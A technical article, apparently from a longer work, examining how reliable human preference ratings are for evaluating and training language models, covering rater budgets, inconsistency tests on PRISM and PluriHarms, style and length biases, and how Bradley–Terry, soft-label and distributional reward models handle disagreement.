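The mean of several ratings is more reliable than one rating because individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.40. This means that 40% of the variance in ratings comes from differences between texts that raters see in common, and 60% comes from everything else, including careless answers and personal taste. Averaging k ratings leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k:

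reliability of the mean = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/k)

For the example, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 with three raters, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 14.

The formula assumes that raters make separate errors. If all ten raters think a user searching for a bank's website wants news, their mean rating will be consistent but wrong. The formula also treats differences in taste as noise, so the mean can be reliable even when raters' tastes are split.

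### More raters or more texts

With a fixed budget, asking more people about each text means covering fewer texts. The table assumes 1,200 ratings with a single-rater reliability of 0.40. The last column gives the standard error of a system's average score, in standard deviations of a single rating.

| Raters per text | Texts | Reliability of each text's mean | Standard error of the system's average |
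|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 240 | 0.77 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.87 | 0.062 |

One rater per text gives the best estimate of a system's average quality but a poor estimate for any particular text. This helps explain why Bing's engineers preferred a little data on many queries to more data on fewer. In training, too, labelling more texts can be more useful than labelling the same texts again, as Lin and colleagues argued in 2014, though they wrote before large language models were trained on feedback.

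Recent research on evaluation favours having many raters judge each text. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per text were often too few, and that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 per text could sometimes work best. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for ratings in categories, and found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough if more than ten people judged each text.

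These results are consistent with the table because the researchers were measuring something else. Homan and colleagues compared a model's ratings with people's mean rating of each text, then averaged the errors. With only three raters per text, that mean is uncertain, which can hide the difference between a better and a worse model. More raters therefore help to predict how people judge each text, while an estimate of an average over texts improves with more texts.

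Both studies treated the ratings of different texts as independent. In practice one person rates many texts, and a harsh rater will be harsh on all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled texts and raters from real datasets to simulate two models, one whose answers matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could distinguish the two models.

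| Dataset | Same raters followed across texts? | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, chatbot safety | Yes | Majority labels | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | Yes | Spread of ratings | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | No | Majority labels | 500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Yes, in batches | Majority labels | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Yes, in batches | Spread of ratings | 1,000 | 20 |

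Keeping track of which rater gave each rating increased the budget for majority labels on the toxic comments fivefold. A developer who treats 100 ratings from one person as 100 independent opinions will therefore be too confident. The best number of raters ranged from one to 100, so no single number suits every evaluation.

With 100 raters per text, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations, too few to represent everything people say to a chatbot. The toxic comments had only five real raters each, so the result for 20 raters comes from drawing repeatedly from the same five. Differences between real models are also more systematic than random alterations.

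### When rankings survive disagreement

Raters can disagree about many texts and still agree about which system is better. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Voorhees, who ranked 33 versions of search systems using labels from different assessors. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.94, which means that, ignoring ties, they ordered about 97% of pairs the same way. People agree far less on individual documents. In a different collection, two groups of trained assessors had a kappa of 0.52.

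Rater mistakes that affect every system alike don't change the ranking. Suppose system A writes a good answer to 60% of prompts and system B to 50%, and raters mislabel a random fifth of the answers. A will seem to succeed on 56% of prompts and B still on 50%. The order is right, but the gap is smaller, so a developer would need about 550 texts per system instead of about 200 for the gap to be twice its standard error.

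If the raters make no random mistakes but reject a fifth of A's good answers for being long, A's apparent success falls to 48%, below B's. Rating more texts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Stable rankings can also hide poor judgements about individuals. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o imitated the participants. Its average preferences for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with the participants' own, but it often missed an individual participant's favourite. Despite the high correlation, one of the two versions of the simulation swapped the top two models, which were close together in the human results.

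A developer can test a ranking of systems by dividing the raters randomly into two groups and ranking the systems separately with each group's labels. If the two rankings differ, there are too few labels or the systems are too similar to rank reliably. If random groups agree but groups divided by country or expertise don't, more labels from the same mix of people won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide which group's ranking to follow.

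## Testing whether the labels record real preferences

Raters can produce a stable ranking of systems even if some of their labels mean nothing. After writing "Hello", one PRISM participant gave the same chatbot reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three different scores: 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found this case, doubt that the participant had any preference about the greeting. They describe four kinds of response that can produce a label and propose tests to tell them apart.

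### Four kinds of response

| Kind | What lies behind the label | Example from PRISM | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | The greeting, with scores of 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
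| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a rater who misread it | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, with scores of 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections, with scores of 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on political opinion. In 1964, Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

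The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decisions. People choose differently when told that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, the person who scored the answer about Kanye West may have noticed its balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on the other. Both are reasonable things to notice, so each score carries some information, but it may not predict how the person would score the answer next time.

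The boundaries between the four kinds are blurred. Someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one can give the same scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations of behaviour.

### Four tests and what they miss

Three of the tests repeat a question with a change that shouldn't matter, and the fourth compares answers to related questions:

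- **Repetition:** the rater judges the same text again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- **Rewording:** the rater judges the same content in different words. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- **Reordering:** the rater sees the same two answers in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests carelessness or a habit of picking one position.
- **Comparison across items:** the rater judges several texts that involve the same value, such as privacy. Scores that fit no single position suggest that the rater doesn't have one.

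No single test is enough. The table shows how often five imaginary raters would repeat their original choice between two answers.

| How the rater chooses | Same pair again | Order swapped | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Goes by whatever the wording brings to mind | 100% | 100% | Less than 100% |
| Takes "helpful" to mean practical | 100% | 100% | 100% |
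| Takes "helpful" to mean comforting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two raters pass every test, and would also look consistent across items, but they interpret "helpful" differently. One might choose the blunt list of tips for the person panicking about a presentation, and the other the warm reply. The tests can't detect this difference because they compare each rater only with herself. If developers mistake it for a difference in values, they may build a personalised model when they only needed to define "helpful".

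To find such raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether groups that otherwise score alike respond differently to one question. A developer can also have raters score practicality and comfort separately, then check which of the two scores better predicts each rater's "helpful" score.

### What the repeated scores in PRISM show

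Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms included planned repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched both datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

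Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the PRISM figure, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In more than half the pairs, the participant was scoring different answers and may have had good reason to score them differently.

An appendix to the same paper reports a much higher rate for PRISM. At the same similarity threshold, it classes 54.9% of 43,933 pairs as inconsistent. PRISM's design may explain the higher rate. Four answers to an opening prompt make six pairs, or about 48,000 across all the conversations. Someone who scores a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is not being inconsistent, so if most of the 43,933 pairs are answers to the same opening prompt, the 54.9% largely measures how much the models' answers differed.

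For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. They classified the remaining 44 by hand: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is in PRISM, because the sample included only pairs with conflicting scores and so left out genuine preferences that produced steady scores.

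Ghafouri and colleagues found that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, which they regard as encouraging. But this result partly follows from their method, because they had already treated generic content as a sign that no real preference was plausible.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases involved two separate occasions. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate two answers that the same model had produced to the same message, and these would sometimes be identical. This seems the most likely origin of one case, a reply about "useful tips on better investing your money" with scores of 100 and 50, since few people would receive that reply in two conversations. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could come from a slider that nobody moved, if it started in the middle. Different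 scores for identical answers on the same screen still show a problem with the labels, but they aren't evidence that an opinion changed over time.

### What seven pairs of prompts show about wording

The search found only seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms, rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the other four each had one prompt that was more harmful. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils should get a higher harm score than asking how it records grades.

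The 35.7% covers all seven pairs, so it includes people who noticed real differences. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the direction the researcher expected.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Here 16.7% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differences over 30 points |
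|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts are the best evidence of unstable judgements, because their average ratings are almost equal but more than a fifth of the raters changed their rating a lot, some up and some down. The reactor prompts are harder to interpret. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group found the first more harmful, either because its wording is more alarming or because they thought it asked for something worse.

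No one in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so even the 16.7% can't be attributed to wording alone. Some of those people might have changed their scores by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. A proper rewording test needs a comparison group that sees the original wording both times. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own small survey, in which two of 15 participants changed a score by at least 15 points after a rewording, but it used only two pairs of harm prompts.

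PluriHarms also has no model responses, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation, so its results provide little evidence of how consistently people choose between two answers.

### Whether removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as they did in a random selection.

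The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so treating all raters equally makes the labels more lenient.

A ceiling on the scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts about self-harm 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater agrees about the order but would score each prompt 30 points higher. The scale stops at 100, so her scores are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 200 for the lenient rater and only 64 for the strict one, although neither has contradicted herself. Dividing by the variance of randomly chosen scores doesn't reliably correct this, because those scores include harmless prompts, where the strict rater's scores can still vary.

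A more basic problem is that the prompts within a theme differ, and PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe ones. A rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have more varied scores than one who gives every self-harm prompt a 95. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters, so the ratio depends heavily on which prompts a theme contains. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the variation in the ratio, so developers can't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

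The finding that filtering reversed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts is based on a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict for 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of prompts, which may be the source of the published figure.

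Some reversals would happen whichever raters were removed, because most of the prompts are borderline and five votes can easily go either way. Researchers could make a better comparison by repeatedly removing a random half of the raters and counting the reversals. To rule out a ceiling effect, they would need to measure inconsistency from repeated prompts, preferably ones with scores near the middle of the scale.

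### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that better statistical models can already handle unreliable raters by estimating how noisy each person is. They reply that a single scale of noise can't represent the difference between a non-attitude, which contains no information, and a constructed preference, which contains information about one way of asking the question. This is persuasive, but their claim that the errors lean towards leniency is less so because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

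Another objection is that errors average out over many labels. They reply that only random errors average out, and that a reaction to an alarming word isn't random when labellers share it. They concede that nobody has shown that using their tests to filter or reweight labels produces a better reward model, and that they don't know how common these problems are outside the two datasets.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their raters were not simply inattentive, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content. This only partly rules out inattention, since someone can pass a check and then skim the next greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that developers still rely on human judgement for safety, personalisation and evaluation, though some people expect human feedback to matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable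 answers.

Repeating items to check consistency adds little to the cost. Suppose five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater repeats her choice 80% of the time in the long run, her score on 20 repeats will usually fall between 60% and 100%, so a developer shouldn't dismiss her for scoring 70%.

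### What planned repeats have found

Researchers get cleaner evidence when they plan their repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose again between the same pairs of answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They so often failed to repeat choices they had first marked "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" labels.

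These unsteady choices may still reflect real preferences. Someone who prefers A to B 60% of the time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. At 90%, the probability is 0.82. Repeating each pair once therefore can't separate a weak preference from no preference, but asking people how strong their preference is helps identify the labels that are likely to stay the same.

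In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, then judged some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Different raters agreed less about meaning than about form, even though they seem to have been fairly consistent in their own judgements of meaning. This is weak evidence because there were only 24 repeats.

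People's general wishes appear steadier than their scores. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, because agreeing takes less effort than writing a new statement. Participants also scored and ranked the same four conversations minutes apart, and the scores and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order (average Kendall's tau of 0.57). In the original PRISM study, the qualities that people called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

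### How much disagreement is carelessness

The rating-budget example in the previous section gave a single rating a reliability of 0.40 and left the remaining 0.60 of the variance unexplained. Repeats make it possible to divide up that 0.60. Suppose the total variance of 1.00 has these parts:

| Part | Variance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40 | Differences between texts that raters see in common |
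| Rater leniency | 0.20 | Some raters score everything higher than others do |
| Rater by text | 0.25 | A rater's lasting reaction to a particular text, apart from her leniency |
| Occasion | 0.15 | Whatever changes when the same rater judges the same text again |

When one rater scores the same text twice, the two scores share every part except the occasion, so their correlation is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.85. Scores from two different raters share only the text part, so their correlation is 0.40. Carelessness mainly affects the occasion part, which is 0.15 of the 0.60 that two raters don't share. The other 0.45, or three quarters, would remain if both raters scored the texts again.

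Asking raters to compare two texts removes the effect of leniency, because a lenient rater raises both scores equally. The remaining variance is 0.80 for each text. Agreement between raters on the difference between two texts rises to 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50, and a rater's agreement with herself is 0.65 / 0.80, or about 0.81.

A fixed 15-point threshold can also mislead. Suppose the scores in this example have a standard deviation of 25 points. The variance due to occasion is then 0.15 × 625, or about 94, and the difference between two scores for the same text has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the errors follow a normal curve, 27% of repeats will differ by 15 points or more, even though the rater's repeated scores correlate at 0.85. A rate of 19.9%, as in PRISM, is therefore compatible with fairly reliable raters.

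To estimate the four parts, a researcher needs several people to rate the same texts, and each of them to rate some texts again on another day. The parts then follow from how strongly different kinds of score vary together:

| Pairs of scores | What they share | Covariance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, same text | Text | 0.40 |
| Same rater, different texts | Leniency | 0.20 |
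| Same rater, same text, different days | Text, leniency and rater by text | 0.85 |

Subtracting 0.40 and 0.20 from 0.85 leaves 0.25 for rater by text, and subtracting 0.85 from the total leaves 0.15 for the occasion. PluriHarms has many people rating the same prompts but no repeat ratings by the same person, so it can't separate these last two parts and would show only their sum, 0.40. PRISM participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts, so there is too little overlap between raters to separate the effect of the text from that of the rater. Repeat ratings have to be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer, because memory makes raters look more consistent than they are.

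Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating stable differences between raters as variance in preferences and inconsistency as an artefact. But the 0.25 in this example would also include differences caused by a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, or who believes a false claim both times she reads it. The 0.40 for the text includes any mistake that most raters share, so it doesn't measure quality alone.

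### Errors that confident wording hides

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied a mistake of this kind. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer in a cautious or an authoritative style, or in simple or complex language. Crowd raters, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

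| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowd raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found almost twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. Style did affect the true number of errors, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But that would lead raters to find more errors in the authoritative answers, so it doesn't explain why they found fewer.

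The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 answers per style, so their 24.6% represents about 14 answers. The models are from 2023, and a current model's errors could be rarer or harder to spot. Still, the crowd missed most errors even without a special instruction.

Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't have revealed the problem. In an earlier part of the study, raters agreed reasonably well on factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Repeating the question probably wouldn't have helped either, so finding such errors takes an independent check of the facts.

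Hosking and colleagues found two other effects that make the labels less independent than they seem. When raters saw answers that a model had written to a different prompt, they correctly called them irrelevant but also judged them less factual, although an answer about sloe gin is just as true when the question was about bicycles. A poor overall impression seems to have affected the other labels. The order of the questions also mattered. When raters checked a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list.

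A developer can use this second effect by asking about accuracy first, so that raters give it more weight in the overall score. But changing the order of the questions halfway through a project would change what the overall score measures.

### Length and style

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. In the later PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. Their models trained on PRISM feedback wrote opening answers of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the version without that training. Accounting for length removed part of the trained models' lead in the ratings.

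Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To check for bias, a researcher could add words but no information to some answers and see whether raters still prefer the longer versions.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the style of the conversations from 1 to 10. After adjusting for length, each extra point for specificity was associated with a preference rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. The increase was 2.3 points for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 1.1 points for acting like a friend rather than a tool. These are only associations, and they depend on how GPT-5.4 scored sycophancy, but it is reassuring that people rewarded specific content more than flattery.

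In the original PRISM data, people gave higher scores to answers that were longer, contained numbered lists or ended in a question, and lower scores to refusals and answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, the features that Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variance in scores. Surface style can therefore bias labels without accounting for most of what people like. But PRISM limited answers to 50 words, which reduced how much length could affect scores.

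A preference for flattery can also be genuine. Someone who enjoys being agreed with may choose the flattering answer again a month later, whichever answer is shown first and however the question is worded, and so pass all four of Ghafouri and colleagues' tests. The labels then record a real preference, but the developer still has to decide whether to train a model to satisfy it.

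## Combining labels and training a reward model on them

Raters can disagree even when their preferences are genuine, but a standard reward model gives each answer one score for everyone. The meaning of that score depends on how training combines the raters' choices.

### What one score does to a divided group

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

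Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. The values below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented.

| Students | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, well off | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40%, low income | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 | |

The labels favour A by 60:40, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B has the higher average value, at 0.70 compared with 0.36 for A. A developer who trains a chatbot to maximise the score pushes it towards A for every student, including the 40% who get nothing from A.

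A group of like-minded students who each pick A 60% of the time would produce the same labels, as with the 75:25 split in the first section. In that case, training on A would do little harm. We can't tell the two cases apart from the vote count, but we could by asking the same students again.

Average value isn't always the right target either. It assumes that one student's 0.5 means the same as another's, and it gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

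### Hidden context and Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In this example it is the student's income, but it could also be the rater's identity, a passing mistake or the criterion the rater had in mind.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof covers only the order of the scores, and it assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model free to give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

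Borda count ranks two answers by majority preference, but adding a third can change their order. Suppose a third answer, C, explains the grant at twice the necessary length, and the well-off students value it at 0.4 and the others at 0.9.

| Answer | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Average share | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
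| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0.60 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares now puts B about 0.31 ahead of A, although 60% of students still prefer A to B. B gained because it wins every comparison with its own padded version, so the developer's choice of which answers to compare has changed the ranking. C still ranks below A despite its higher average value.

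Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the well-off students claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%. Most paid raters have little reason to try this, but users with a stake in the chatbot's answers might.

The ranking does match average value if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to the value of each answer, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Simple misjudgements might meet this condition. The students' incomes don't, because a low income lowers the value of A and raises the value of B.

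Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons. In the student example, if the low-income group valued A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, instead of 0 and 1, every label would stay the same, but the averages would be 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B. To find out which answer is better on average, the developer needs to know how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

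### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual raters' labels from two datasets whose developers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

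They then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
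| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements and that rater errors cause far fewer. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also classified only the pairs that raters disagreed on. Answers often differ in length even when raters agree, so the 38% and 44% don't show that length caused the disagreements. Without repeat ratings, the researchers also couldn't tell whether a rater preferred short answers or had no real preference.

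Zhang and colleagues' tests of reward models don't depend on these causes. One model was trained on the raters' combined labels to predict helpfulness scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 when raters disagreed and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred each answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as treating disputed pairs much like agreed ones, but 1.22 is about halfway between the gaps for agreed winners and ties. It is still worrying that the most divisive pairs got a larger gap than disputed pairs in general.

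They also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores is a sign of disagreement. Given one pair with strong disagreement and one with agreement, standard reward models gave the disputed pair the smaller gap only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so a developer can't find divisive answers by looking for close scores.

### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels, the share of raters who chose each answer, instead of the majority's answer. Training on every vote separately, as in the earlier 75:25 example, has the same effect. Either way, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the raters' split. If the model trains only on the majority's answer, it learns to treat a 60:40 split like a unanimous vote, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of that answer approaches 1.

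Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared these approaches. Among small models trained on MultiPref, the soft-label model had a Brier score of 0.236 on the PPE-P benchmark, and the majority-label model had 0.295. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model's score. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the majority-label model was more accurate than the soft-label model, at 75.9% against 71.7%.

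Soft labels need several raters per pair, and four is a small sample. If only 60% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen raters will still all choose it 13% of the time. Soft labels also don't show why a vote was split, since the students and the uncertain group both produce a gap of 0.41 in favour of A.

### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models and gives each a weight. For every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher should match the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, for example, a model with weight 0.6 could score A higher and another with weight 0.4 could score B higher. The method needs several raters per pair but doesn't need to know who they are. It adds one model at a time and fits each to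 the remaining error.

In tests on four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than the best possible single model that always predicts the majority choice. That baseline is easy to beat. When votes on a pair split 60:40, its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 60% and have no error. One of the datasets used scores from models in place of human votes.

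The main advantage is that the developer can then train a different chatbot on each reward model. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these chatbots: show the user several answers or merge them into one, pick the chatbot that suits the user's stated preference, or choose one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

These reward models don't necessarily represent real groups of people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two travel guides and 60% prefer the more formal of two letters. The same people may have been in the majority both times, or the two majorities may have overlapped only partly. Infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same vote shares, and the method only finds one of them.

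### Reward models that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a single reward model to predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 feedback data, in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion for each pair, so the criterion was hidden context. In the normal-curve version, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in value after training on helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on harmlessness labels alone and 53% after training on both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined labels mixed different standards.

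The researchers then tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above a safe one. They also counted how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model and labels | Harmful reply preferred | Helpful answer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
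| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, both, ranked by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, both, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers ranked each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. The same rule would favour B for the students, because B's lowest value is 0.5 and A's is 0. The rule suits safety better than fiction, where it would penalise any story that some readers love and others hate. The jailbreaks are from 2023, so the percentages are out of date.

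Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on graded labels. They treated a difference in value below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Given a strongly disputed pair and an agreed pair, guessing would identify the disputed one half the time. The normal-curve version identified it 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the spread of helpfulness scores reached 65% in HelpSteer2. These models picked the preferred answer about as accurately as standard ones.

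The models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained estimate the probability that A beats B as if the values of the two answers were independent. For the students, this estimate would be wrong even if the model had the right distributions. A is worth 0.6 with probability 0.6, and B is worth 0.5 with probability 0.6. If the values were independent, A would win only when both of these happened, or 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In fact A wins 60% of the time, because the students who give A its high value also give B its low value. A model that assumes independence would have to get the distributions wrong to match the 60%. The normal-curve model that Zhang and colleagues trained allows for a correlation between the two values during training. But it bases the correlation on the share of raters who called the pair a tie, so it can't produce a negative correlation like the students'.

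### Why comparisons leave the spread undetermined

Fang and colleagues point out another problem. In a normal-curve model that treats the two values as independent, the chance that A beats B depends only on this ratio:

(mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)

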